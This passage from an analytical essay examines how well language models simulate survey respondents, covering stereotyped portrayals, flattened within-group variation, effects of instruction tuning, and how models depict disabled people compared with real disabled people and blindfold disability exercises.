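The newest models also appear to role-play stereotypes. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes simulated American partisans who read a briefing before giving their opinions. With GPT-5.1, their views of the opposing party moved in the wrong direction, and their views of their own party moved too far. With Gemini, their views of the opposing party were close to real people's, but their views of their own party moved in the wrong direction. The paper attributes GPT-5.1's errors to a stereotype of hostility to the other side and Gemini's to a stereotype of loyalty to one's own. The comparison does not test whether actual outsiders hold these stereotypes.

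Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in the models' favor in *From Fallback to Frontline*, which did include both insiders and outsiders. They asked people and models, including recent GPT models, to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with those groups' own ratings. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group, and about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings.

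That last result is less impressive than it seems. If 60 percent of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's yes or no is a very poor guide to that percentage. Even the average of four members' answers typically misses it by about 24 percentage points, so a model can match that average and still be far off. The task is also annotation, where Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal, and the model openly estimates what others think instead of speaking as one of them.

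Amin and colleagues show that people are not necessarily good at predicting the average opinion of a group they belong to, and that a model can do better. The model's advantage shrank for smaller groups. In a second dataset, the model they tested made larger errors for more specific groups and, generally, for rarer ones. Humans also did better than most of the models at estimating which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently.

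## Flattening: simulated groups whose members are too alike

Wang and colleagues found flattening, the loss of variation within a group, in all four of their models. Flattening can mislead a researcher even when the simulated average is exactly right.

On a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, suppose half the patients with some condition value their health at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3, perhaps because only some of them are in pain. If every simulated patient says 0.6, the mean is correct. Now suppose surgeons offer an operation that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient. A patient who maximizes expected value accepts if p is greater than the value they give their current health. If p is 0.75, the patients at 0.3 accept and those at 0.9 refuse, but every simulated patient accepts. If p is 0.5, half the real patients still accept, but no simulated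 patient does. The simulated acceptance rate is therefore 50 percentage points too high in the first case and 50 points too low in the second.

The simulation also hides the value of letting patients choose. When p is 0.75, operating on everyone, as the simulated answers imply, raises the average value by 0.15. Operating only on patients who want surgery raises it by 0.225, because those who would be worse off don't have it.

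### Variation within groups and between them

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into two parts. For an answer V and a group G,

Var(V) = E[Var(V | G)] + Var(E[V | G]).

The first part is the average variance within groups, which flattening reduces, and the second is the variance of the groups' means. We can distinguish flattening from other faults by adding a second patient group of the same size, B, in which half the patients value their state at 0.6 and half at 1.0.

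| Sample | Group A | Group B | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| Wrong averages only | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| Flattened only | all 0.6 | all 0.8 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Flattened, difference exaggerated | all 0.43 | all 0.97 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

A simulation can get the averages wrong and still keep all of the variation. A flattened simulation can make group membership look far more important than it is, even if the gap between groups stays the same. Here the gap between A and B is still 0.2, but group membership accounts for all of the variance instead of 13 percent of it. The error in the last row is the hardest to catch because the overall mean is right and the total variance is nearly right. A researcher who checks only those two figures would accept a sample in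 which all members of each group agree.

A simulation can also get the links between answers wrong, and checking one question at a time won't reveal the error. Suppose patients who rate their health at 0.3 mostly want the operation and those who rate it at 0.9 mostly don't. A simulation could reproduce the even split on each question but pair the answers at random. Many simulated patients would then rate their health at 0.3 but not want the operation.

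### How much variation goes missing

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current models the survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Each profile listed the person's age, sex and country, followed by answers to some 40 other questions on topics such as hardship, trust, religion, education and income. The models then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

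Within income groups, the real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The average was 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 24 percent lower, and between 0.86 and 1.02 for the other five models, 53 to 60 percent lower. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers were the most uniform. The simulated income groups also differed slightly too much from each other. In the real answers, life satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step on a ten-step income scale, while in the models' predictions it rose by 0.24 to 0.28.

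The models' answers varied less than people's but kept much of the pattern across income groups. Life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people, and Powdthavee tested whether the models reproduced this. Comparing raw standard deviations can mislead. If standard deviations of 3 and 2 became 1.5 and 1, half of the spread would be gone, but the first group would still be one and a half times as varied as the second. Powdthavee therefore divided each income group's standard deviation by the average across groups, separately for the people and for each model.

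By this measure, people in the lowest income group varied 45 percent more than average, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions for them varied 58 percent more than Claude's average. In the seventh income group, people varied 15 percent less than average and Claude's predictions varied 17 percent less. In the highest group, people varied about as much as average, but Claude's predictions varied 22 percent more. All six models also predicted more variation among unemployed people and among those who feel little control over their lives, which matches the survey. The models matched the survey less closely within individual countries, and they often got wrong how many people were very satisfied or very dissatisfied.

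The shrinkage alone is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the prompt told each model to answer "as that person would most likely answer it". A profile never fully determines life satisfaction, so a single best guess per profile leaves out the variation that the profile doesn't explain. If the profiles explained 16 percent of the variance, for example, perfect predictions of each person's expected answer would have 16 percent of the real variance and 40 percent of the real standard deviation. That 60 percent reduction in standard deviation is as large as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and it would occur without misunderstanding anyone. Powdthavee found that two ordinary statistical methods, fitted to the survey's own answers, also shrank the spread and kept much of the income pattern.

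By the same arithmetic, Gemini's larger spread would be correct only if the profiles explained about 57 percent of the variance, so some of its extra variation may be noise. Powdthavee warns against ranking the models by how much they shrank the spread, because their providers' default settings differ.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the surviving pattern comes from details in the profiles other than income. Powdthavee had Claude predict life satisfaction for 2,000 of the profiles at each of the ten income levels, with everything else unchanged. Higher income raised the average prediction, but the spread did not fall steadily with income as it does among real people. When Powdthavee instead removed income from the profiles, the spread of predictions still differed between people's actual income groups almost exactly as before. Poorer people's circumstances presumably differ from one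 another in ways that affected the model's predictions.

If the economist who wants to survey blind women describes the respondent in the persona prompt only as blind, female and 45, every copy has the same profile. There are then no differences between profiles to produce the variation that Powdthavee's models preserved.

### Differences between groups can go either way

The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated respondents meant to mirror particular people. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that these respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), an overview of the same research, adds that errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew has a stake in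 the matter because it polls the American public and interviews only real people, as Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, said in a Pew interview about polling.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about group differences. Its simulated respondents answered surveys on behalf of real panelists, and their answers made groups look more alike than they are. Differences in circumstances remained, but differences in attitudes shrank or reversed, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups.

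Flattening could produce both results. Suppose a model gives every member of a group that group's majority answer. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, the simulated figures are 100 and 0, and a gap of 10 points becomes a gap of 100. If 80 percent and 60 percent agree, both simulated figures are 100, and a gap of 20 points disappears. In both cases, the error would come with near-unanimous answers within each group. Real models are less extreme, and none of these studies tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the direction of the error should vary from question to question.

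Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models' answers with those of American and Canadian groups in ten surveys, on topics from health and crime to values. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On balance, giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the answers the models gave when assigned a group persona.

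Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they also erased group differences in access to services and other parts of lived experience, whereas *Necessary for What?* found that differences in circumstances survive. The panelists' records may explain the disagreement, since a record that lists someone's circumstances leaves the model less to guess. Ratto's result is more relevant for a persona made of a few labels.

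Accurate overall figures give little assurance that a simulation represents subgroups well. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey firm Verasight describes its attempt to build the strongest simulation it could. The simulation recovered the broad outline of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else and in breakdowns by group. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits from this finding. However, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large academic survey of American voters and also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which advocates of the method often cite as its strength.

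### Matching the answers but not the people

Even if a researcher corrected all of this, so that the simulated answers to every question had the same distribution as the real ones, the sample could still contain respondents unlike anyone in the population, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) show in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*.

Kumagae and Kaneko calculate a score they call the respondent coverage gap. They treat each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 survey questions, and measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then take the distance that only 5 percent of real respondents exceed and divide it by the equivalent distance between real respondents. A second sample of real people scores 1.00. A score of 1.27 means that this distance, which reflects the people hardest to match, is 27 percent longer to a simulated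 respondent than to another real person.

The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on American data from the World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. Kumagae and Kaneko also created artificial respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that question, so that a respondent's hundred answers were unrelated. These respondents scored 1.16 and 1.25 on the two surveys, better than any of the models. A statistical method that also copied how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09.

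The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. To make it fairer, they adjusted the models' answers until the answers to each question had the right distribution. The scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second. With this adjustment, the models beat random drawing, but none matched the method that copied pairs of answers.

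A coverage gap can arise in two ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 12B and Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents who were close to typical people, so unusual people had no counterpart. This is flattening across a whole questionnaire. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5 9B produced some respondents whose combinations of answers were unusually far from any real person's. Kumagae and Kaneko liken this second pattern to misportrayal, although their test includes no imitations by outsiders.

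Generating more respondents helped little. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three open models still scored 1.09 to 1.13, and the trend implied they would need at least 500,000 to reach 1.00. Larger models and longer reasoning usually lowered the score, but they also made the simulated respondents more typical.

Simulated answers can also be too coherent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) separates this failure from two others, a restricted range and demographic effects that no human data support. The unsupported effects appeared when the researchers changed one demographic detail at a time. The models' answers changed with every detail, even though a real respondent's age or region often has no bearing on a particular answer.

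### Why training on text need not flatten

When developers train a model on text, the log loss penalizes it at each point by −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that follows. A common explanation for flattening, that training rewards a model for giving the most probable answer, misdescribes this process.

Suppose that in some context 70 percent of writers continue with "yes" and 30 percent with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an expected loss of

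L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q equals the true share of 0.7. The loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model gives almost no probability to something that happens 30 percent of the time. Log loss penalizes flattening for any number of options, because the expected loss equals the entropy of the true distribution, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

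Scoring models by accuracy rewards flattening. If 70 percent of a group would answer "yes" to a question and the rest "no", a model that always answers "yes" will be right 70 percent of the time. One that answers at random in the true proportions will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers who choose a model or a prompt by how often it matches individual respondents may therefore be choosing the one that flattens most.

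The argument applies only to the best possible model, and real models fall short of it. It also concerns the distribution of text, which may be narrower than the distribution of people. If patients who have settled into an ordinary life with their condition seldom write about it, a perfect model of what patients write will miss them. Still, the argument means that learning from text does not inherently cause flattening, so other causes deserve attention.

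### Tuning and the single answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the next stage of training, when developers tune a model to follow instructions. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78 percent of replies. When they told it to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, it answered A every time.

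The same models did better before tuning. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to become the other. Always answering A when the requested split is 70–30 gives an error of 0.30. In three families of small open models, the untuned versions had an average error of about 0.20 and the tuned versions between 0.34 and 0.54. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from each stage, the error rose from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages. More training does not by itself increase the error. A Qwen model with a great deal of further training, but none on following instructions, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original.

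This is strong evidence that tuning makes the problem worse, but not that tuning is the only cause, since the untuned models also failed on the harder targets. A plausible reason is that raters and automatic graders judge one reply at a time, so a model scores best by repeating the highest-scoring reply.

The experiment also shows why raising the temperature helps so little. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's top option was over a million times as probable as the next. Turning those odds into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

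An earlier paper, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025), found a similar effect with concepts. It tested ten open models on two tasks on which people disagree with one another: matching words such as "chalk" and "obligation" to colors, and judging which animals or politicians are most alike. Simulated individuals generally disagreed no more, and often less, in models tuned on human or AI ratings than in their counterparts without such tuning. Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. No model was as diverse as people on the color task, and only a few models without this tuning were on the similarity task.

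Tuning does not seem to erase what a model has learned about how opinions vary. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the American public's answers to 100 Pew survey questions in two ways. The usual method, which calls the model once for each of 100 personas, had an average error of 0.46. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not reduce it. When the researchers instead asked the model once per question how the public's answers would divide, the average error fell to 0.22. On the 25 questions where this second method did worst, its error was still lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the personas.

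An error of 0.22 is still large, because more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to remove it. A description is also an observer's estimate, like the percentages that Amin and colleagues asked for. A researcher who uses one is no longer simulating respondents, but that may not matter if the aim is to learn how a group's answers are divided.

For researchers who need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues tried shuffling the answer options and rewording the question each time they queried the model. The error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans came closer to the real one, so the added variation is not pure noise. It is still an odd source of disagreement, since the personas differ partly because the question was worded differently for each.

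### Thin personas

When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57 percent of the persona–question pairs produced the same answer every time. Each persona consisted of six facts (race, sex, age, education, income and party), and thousands of people with different opinions share any such combination, so a single repeated answer misrepresents them as agreeing. The repetition would not necessarily be a fault if each persona stood for one person, since a real person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat her answer too.

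The two causes therefore compound each other. A persona with few details leaves a lot of real disagreement unexplained, and a tuned model that gives one answer per persona discards that disagreement, while a more detailed persona leaves less to discard. When Kumagae and Kaneko put all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt instead of up to three, the coverage gap shrank for every model on both surveys. The model had generated those answers itself, so they made each simulated respondent more distinct without adding any facts about a real person.

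Adding detail to a profile does not guarantee realistic variety. Powdthavee's profiles had dozens of entries, and the predictions still varied too little. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than personas did, but the models still fell well short of human diversity. They suggest that identity labels may not capture what makes individuals think differently.

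### When the surviving pattern is enough

Some uses of simulated respondents need only an average. If every simulated patient rates a health state at 0.6 and the true mean is 0.6, a QALY calculation gives the same result as it would with real patients' varied ratings. The risk is that the simulated mean is wrong, which flattening neither causes nor rules out.

A researcher planning a survey can also use a flattened simulation to decide which groups to sample more heavily. If the simulated answers vary most among poor or unemployed people, it makes sense to recruit more of them, because a varied group's average takes more interviews to estimate precisely. Powdthavee proposes roughly this use, as a guide to where human data matter most. The simulation only has to rank the groups correctly by how much their answers vary, and the evidence so far covers one question, about life satisfaction, with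 detailed profiles.

It is less safe to use simulated data to judge how large a difference is. *Plausible but Not Valid* lists over-confident effect sizes among the dangers, and Powdthavee's figures show how they could arise. Researchers often express a difference between groups in standard deviations. A half-point difference in life satisfaction is 0.23 standard deviations with the real spread of 2.17 but 0.58 with GPT-5.6 Luna's spread of 0.86, so a small effect looks moderate. The margin of error around an average shrinks by the same factor, so the average looks two and a half times as precise as it would with the same number of real people.

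Flattened answers are unsuitable for estimating how many people fall above or below a threshold, such as the share of patients who would accept a dangerous operation or who find their condition unbearable. They are also poor for identifying types of patient, which depends on which answers occur together in the same person. When simulated psychiatric patients have uniform symptom profiles, it is likewise hard to learn from them how patients with the same diagnosis differ.

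Stretching the simulated answers until they have the right variance does not solve this. The right variance has to be measured in people, and stretching still cannot reproduce a division such as real patients answering either 0.3 or 0.9. If every simulated patient answers 0.6, there is no variation to stretch. If the simulated answers cluster loosely around 0.6, stretching only widens the cluster and leaves most of them in the middle, where no real patient is. Corrections that use some real patients' answers can do better if there are enough of those answers to reveal the division.

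## Disabled people as language models portray them

Language models portray disabled people's lives in two ways that seem to contradict each other. The social media posts that models write as disabled people are usually more cheerful than those disabled people write themselves. But when models fill in questionnaires as disabled people, their answers tend to show less education, lower earnings and lower life satisfaction than when they answer as people with no stated disability. An economist might therefore draw opposite conclusions about how well a simulated blind woman's life is going, depending on whether she is asked to describe it or to rate it from 0 to 10.

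### Posts written as disabled people

The cheerful picture comes from *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, by Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher. They told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. In each social media post, the model introduced itself and did one of six things, such as describing the day's activities or asking the community a question. Each model wrote ten posts for each of the 36 combinations of persona and task, for 360 posts per model and 1,080 in all.

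For comparison, the researchers collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. They used Mixtral to screen out posts by relatives, doctors and other outsiders, and three annotators then reviewed a sample of the remaining posts.

A program scored the sentiment of each post from −1 to 1 and counted anything above 0.05 as positive. By this measure, between 96.4 and 99.7 percent of each model's posts were positive, while 53.1 percent of the Reddit posts were negative. A second program, which looked for signs of depression, found moderate signs in 26.3 percent of the Reddit posts and severe signs in 20.4 percent. Among the 1,080 simulated posts, it found moderate signs in 16 and severe signs in none. It therefore found no moderate or severe signs in at least 164 of the 180 posts that the models wrote as people with depression.

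The depression forum does not explain the difference. It supplied 204 of the Reddit posts, and the depression persona supplied about the same share of the simulated posts. Even if the program flagged every post from the depression forum, it must also have flagged more than a third of the posts from the other five forums.

The researchers also looked for emotional words that were significantly more common in one set than in the other. Words typical of the models included "community", "journey", "inclusion", "grateful" and "victory", while those typical of Reddit included "job", "pain", "doctor", "money" and "unemployed". The models' list also had "frustration" and "overwhelming", but the models usually made such difficulties part of a story that led from a challenge through growth to acceptance. Writing as an autistic person, Gemini described how hard it was to bear loud noises and bright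 lights, then added, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". Many of the Reddit posts had no such resolution. One autistic writer described always being close to a meltdown and not wanting to talk to anyone or go anywhere.

Idealization means portraying a group's life as more positive than its members describe it. "Inspiration porn" is a narrower term for portrayals that use disabled people mainly to inspire everyone else, typically by praising their courage in overcoming adversity. A simulated post about a pleasant lunch could idealize blind people's lives without being inspiration porn, while a post about victory and determination comes closer to the term. Critics object that such inspirational stories turn disability into a test of character and divert attention from obstacles that society could remove. Bombieri and colleagues note that one disabled person might appreciate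 being portrayed as a model of resilience, while another might find it disrespectful to the pain they endure.

### How far the Reddit comparison can be trusted

The models and the Reddit users were writing for different purposes. The prompts asked for an introduction, and people who introduce themselves to strangers tend to be upbeat. Many people go to a forum because something has gone wrong, and "advice" and "vent" were among the words typical of the Reddit posts. The researchers had no matching set of posts by people without disabilities, so they could not tell how much of the negative tone was due to Reddit. The 53 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often disabled people feel bad about their lives.

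The measurements are also crude. The lexicon used to count emotional words ignores negation, so "not happy" counts as a happy expression. The depression program may have responded more to tone than to content. In one quoted post, Mixtral, writing as a person with depression, describes struggling to get out of bed and feeling sudden waves of sadness, then turns to self-care and the resilience of the human spirit. The post describes depression in the composed voice of an awareness campaign. No disabled people evaluated the simulated posts, although they could have judged whether that voice was the problem.

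All three models are small or old by current standards, and the researchers warn that updates may change the results. The difference in subject matter seems most likely to hold despite these objections. Even a cheerful introduction can mention a job or a shortage of money, but the models' posts did so much less often than the Reddit users' posts.

### Disabled personas compared with generic ones

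A second comparison in the same study does not use Reddit. Each model wrote another 360 posts simply as "a person". Nearly all of these were positive too, but about different things. Words typical of the generic personas included "career", "adventure", "festival", "dinner" and "sunset", while those typical of the disabled personas included "inclusion", "accessible", "proud" and "strength". The generic personas went hiking, worked on freelance projects and cooked pasta. The disabled personas wrote less about work and leisure and more about disability.

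The prompts explain part of this. For one of the six activities, the prompt asked disabled personas to share experiences related to their disability, while the generic version asked for experiences related to "your status". This is presumably why "status" is among the words typical of the generic posts. The other five activities were the same for both.

In all three models, the disabled personas' posts also contained a smaller share of words associated with joy and anticipation, and a larger share associated with sadness, than other personas' posts. The models therefore made disabled people sound happier than disabled Reddit users but less happy than other personas. Much of the apparent contradiction between posts and questionnaires arises because the claim that models idealize disability compares the disabled personas with real disabled people, while the claim that models disparage it compares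 them with other personas.

### Disabled personas in questionnaires

In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) told four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) to act as a person living in the United States and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about that person. Each model filled in the questionnaire 200 times. The researchers then repeated the procedure with one extra sentence in the prompt, such as "You are a person with a disability".

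Without that sentence, the models produced very similar personas. The most common profile was a white, American-born professional aged 30 to 34 with a degree and a full-time job. Gemma produced only seven different questionnaires in 200 attempts. None of the 800 generic personas had a disability. Their average life satisfaction was between 7.4 and 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the model, compared with 5.96 in a survey of real Americans.

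Adding a disability to a persona changed more answers than adding a sex or an ethnicity. Three of the models gave every generic persona at least a bachelor's degree, but disabled personas most often had some college education or an associate degree. They also earned markedly less, and many worked fewer hours or not at all. The only divorced personas were disabled. Life satisfaction fell in every model, dropping from 7.4 to 4.3 in Gemma.

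The order of the questions may have made that drop larger. The last two were whether the respondent had a disability and how satisfied they were with life, so each model rated the persona's life just after stating that the persona was disabled. This order might also influence a human respondent. Bombieri and Rospocher did not try a different order.

They did compare the disabled personas' age, sex and ethnicity with census figures for disabled Americans:

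| | Census | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 42.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Female | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| White | 67.7% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The disabled personas were older than the generic ones, as disabled people are on average, but still far too young. Almost all were women, although about half of disabled Americans are men. Anyone who used these personas to represent disabled people would leave out nearly all disabled men and many older disabled women.

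### Real disadvantages and imagined ones

The stereotype that disabled people work less and earn less has some basis in fact. In 2025, 22.8 percent of Americans with a disability had a job, compared with 65.2 percent of those without a disability, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). Unemployment, which counts only people who are looking for work, was 8.3 percent for disabled people and 4.1 percent for others. Part of the employment gap exists because many disabled people have retired, but the gap is also large among people of working age. In February 2026, 41.8 percent of working-age disabled people were working or looking for work, compared with 78.1 percent of other working-age people, according to the Kessler Foundation (2026).

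A simulation that gave disabled and nondisabled personas the same work and pay would therefore be wrong, because it would idealize. The models changed their answers about work and pay in the right direction. Their more obvious mistake was the starting point, where everyone has a degree and an office job, unlike in the United States. Bombieri and Rospocher acknowledge that some of the patterns they found, including the link with divorce, also appear in population studies. They object to models reproducing such patterns without context, as if the patterns were fixed traits of disabled people.

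Life satisfaction is different, because it depends on how people judge their own circumstances. The study has no real average for disabled Americans, so it can't show how far off Gemma's 4.3 is. Gemma's generic figure of 7.4 was already 1.4 points above the average for the public, so part of the fall cancels that error. But 4.3 is also 1.7 points below the public average and below the midpoint of the scale. Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind* cites a survey of 500 blind adults whose average was well above the midpoint of a standard life-satisfaction scale. The scales differ and blindness is only one disability, but the result agrees with the disability paradox.

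Both outsiders and models can learn from published statistics that disabled people have less paid work, but those statistics don't show how satisfied disabled people are. If Gemma inferred "dissatisfied" from "disabled, divorced and poorly paid", many outsiders would do the same, though disabled people's own answers often contradict that inference.

### How one model could produce both pictures

Differences between models can't explain the contrast, because both studies tested GPT-4o mini. It wrote the most uniformly positive posts of the three models, but on the questionnaire it too gave disabled personas lower life satisfaction.

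In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) found both pictures in one set of interviews with GPT-4o mini. They simulated four students who had one afternoon to complete a group assignment. One student's profile included "autistic", and the others knew this. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times, giving each student the autistic role in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, they had the model answer interview questions as the students.

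When the model played the autistic student, it rated how well the others treated it at 9.2 out of 10 on average, but in 75.5 percent of the interviews it reported difficulties because the other student was not autistic. When it played the other students, it reported difficulties because of the partner's autism in only 34.9 percent of the interviews, but in 77 percent it reported treating the autistic student differently. As the autistic student, it rated the extent of different treatment at only 2.2 out of 10. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent. They recommend that developers draw on the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and that neither side is solely at fault.

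The interviews contained no answers from real autistic students, and a question that names a cause for difficulties may encourage a model to report some. The high rating for treatment was also a number, which suggests that the contrast is not simply between free text and numbers. Park and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT evaluated two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often praised that résumé excessively while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

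Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher suggest that the two pictures have different causes. Models learn from web text, which often associates disability with negative emotions, but tuning discourages language that might offend. Despair in a post written as a disabled person might look offensive to someone rating the model's replies, whereas pride and gratitude would seem safe. A questionnaire contains less for tuning to discourage, because ticking a low income bracket isn't impolite, so the answers would reflect the associations learned from the web.

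None of these researchers tested this hypothesis by comparing the same model before and after tuning, but it has some indirect support. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* reports that older models such as BERT and GPT-2, which were not tuned this way, treated sentences that mentioned disability as more negative or toxic, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about disability more positively.

But tuning may affect questionnaires as well. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports that models from several developers shift their answers to personality tests towards desirable traits, and that larger and newer models do so more. This fits the generic personas, who were all implausibly content, but does not explain why the disabled personas were not. The cheerful posts could also be explained without tuning, since the web contains many uplifting profiles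 of disabled people, which a model might imitate when asked for a social media introduction.

Researchers could test this directly by giving both tasks to the untuned and tuned versions of an open model. If the hypothesis is right, tuning should make the posts much more cheerful and leave the questionnaire answers almost unchanged.

No one has run that test yet, and the method of asking may determine the result. Converting a model's free-text reactions into ratings, as PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive did with simulated shoppers, could produce a higher value for life with a condition than asking the same model for a number.

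### What a blindfold teaches

People have long tried to learn about disability by imitating it. Schools and training courses ask sighted people to wear blindfolds or people who can walk to use wheelchairs, usually for less than an hour. These exercises are also called disability simulations, although they involve no computer.

Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, tested what people learn from these exercises. In two experiments, they randomly assigned some university students to spend about half an hour blindfolded, pouring water, sorting coins and finding their way around the psychology building. The other students did the same tasks without a blindfold, watched a video of the exercise or heard a description of it. All the students then estimated how well the average blind person could do various jobs and manage everyday life, compared with a sighted person.

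The blindfolded students gave blind people significantly lower ratings, by 0.55 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Across both experiments, 52 percent of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able to live independently than a sighted person, compared with 32 percent of the other students. They also believed that blind people feel more fear, anger and confusion from day to day, and predicted that they themselves would adapt to blindness more slowly and less completely.

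Silverman, who is blind, attributes this to the blindfold recreating only the first minutes after a sudden loss of sight, when a person has no idea how to pour water without looking. Someone who has been blind for twenty years has learned techniques for this and no longer gives them much thought, and someone blind from birth never went through the loss. Students also learn little from the exercise about discrimination or inaccessible websites, which a person encounters only over time. They judged long-term life with blindness from a simulation of its hardest half hour, much as healthy people who imagine being on dialysis seem to picture the first weeks.

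If this explanation is right, an exercise that teaches a skill should have a different effect. *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017) describes a pilot study in which students of occupational and physical therapy learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and cross a room, and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand and some assistive tools. Afterwards, they thought people with these disabilities felt happier and healthier than they had previously assumed. The study seems to have had no comparison group, so part of the change could have come from students realizing what answer the researchers hoped for.

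Disability simulations can improve attitudes toward disabled people. In a 1972 experiment, students who had spent 25 minutes in a wheelchair felt more empathy for people with physical disabilities, and four months later they were more willing to volunteer to help a disabled person. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) combined 12 studies of exercises with wheelchairs, crutches and similar aids. Participants became much more fearful and anxious, but their views on social inclusion improved slightly, and at later follow-ups they held fewer stereotypes. Each average comes from only two to five studies, so none is very reliable.

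These findings are compatible because sympathy and accuracy are different things. *Crip for a Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) found that simulations of several disabilities made students feel warmer towards disabled people, but also more helpless and embarrassed, and did not improve their attitudes to interacting with disabled people. Silverman argues that many of the problems disabled people face come from pity and low expectations rather than callousness. If so, more sympathy may not help. The same caution applies to a model's warm tone when it writes as a disabled person.

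*AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2020) describes a project to improve word prediction for people who communicate through a device because of severe speech and motor disabilities. The developers had little text from such people, so they paid online workers to imagine what they would say if they were disabled. The workers tended to write requests for water and questions about who would drive them to the doctor, but people who use these devices also want to talk about their hobbies and interests. Like the models' posts, the imagined sentences left out much of ordinary life. Unlike those posts, they were not especially inspiring, so outsiders evidently have more than one stereotype of disability.

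In UTS's *Simulation blues* (2017), a partially sighted teacher quotes the late disability activist Stella Young, who proposed a simpler method: "No props required! Just talk to disabled people". The teacher shows students how to use a screen reader, which reads a screen aloud, instead of blindfolding them.

### Tools that do not speak as a disabled person

Designers of websites and apps often have to make decisions between rounds of testing with disabled users, and simulated users are a tempting substitute. In *NeuroDivSim*, Beckefeld and Detjen (2026) present a tool that uses a language model but never has it speak as a neurodivergent person. They cite the experiments by Silverman and colleagues as one reason for this.

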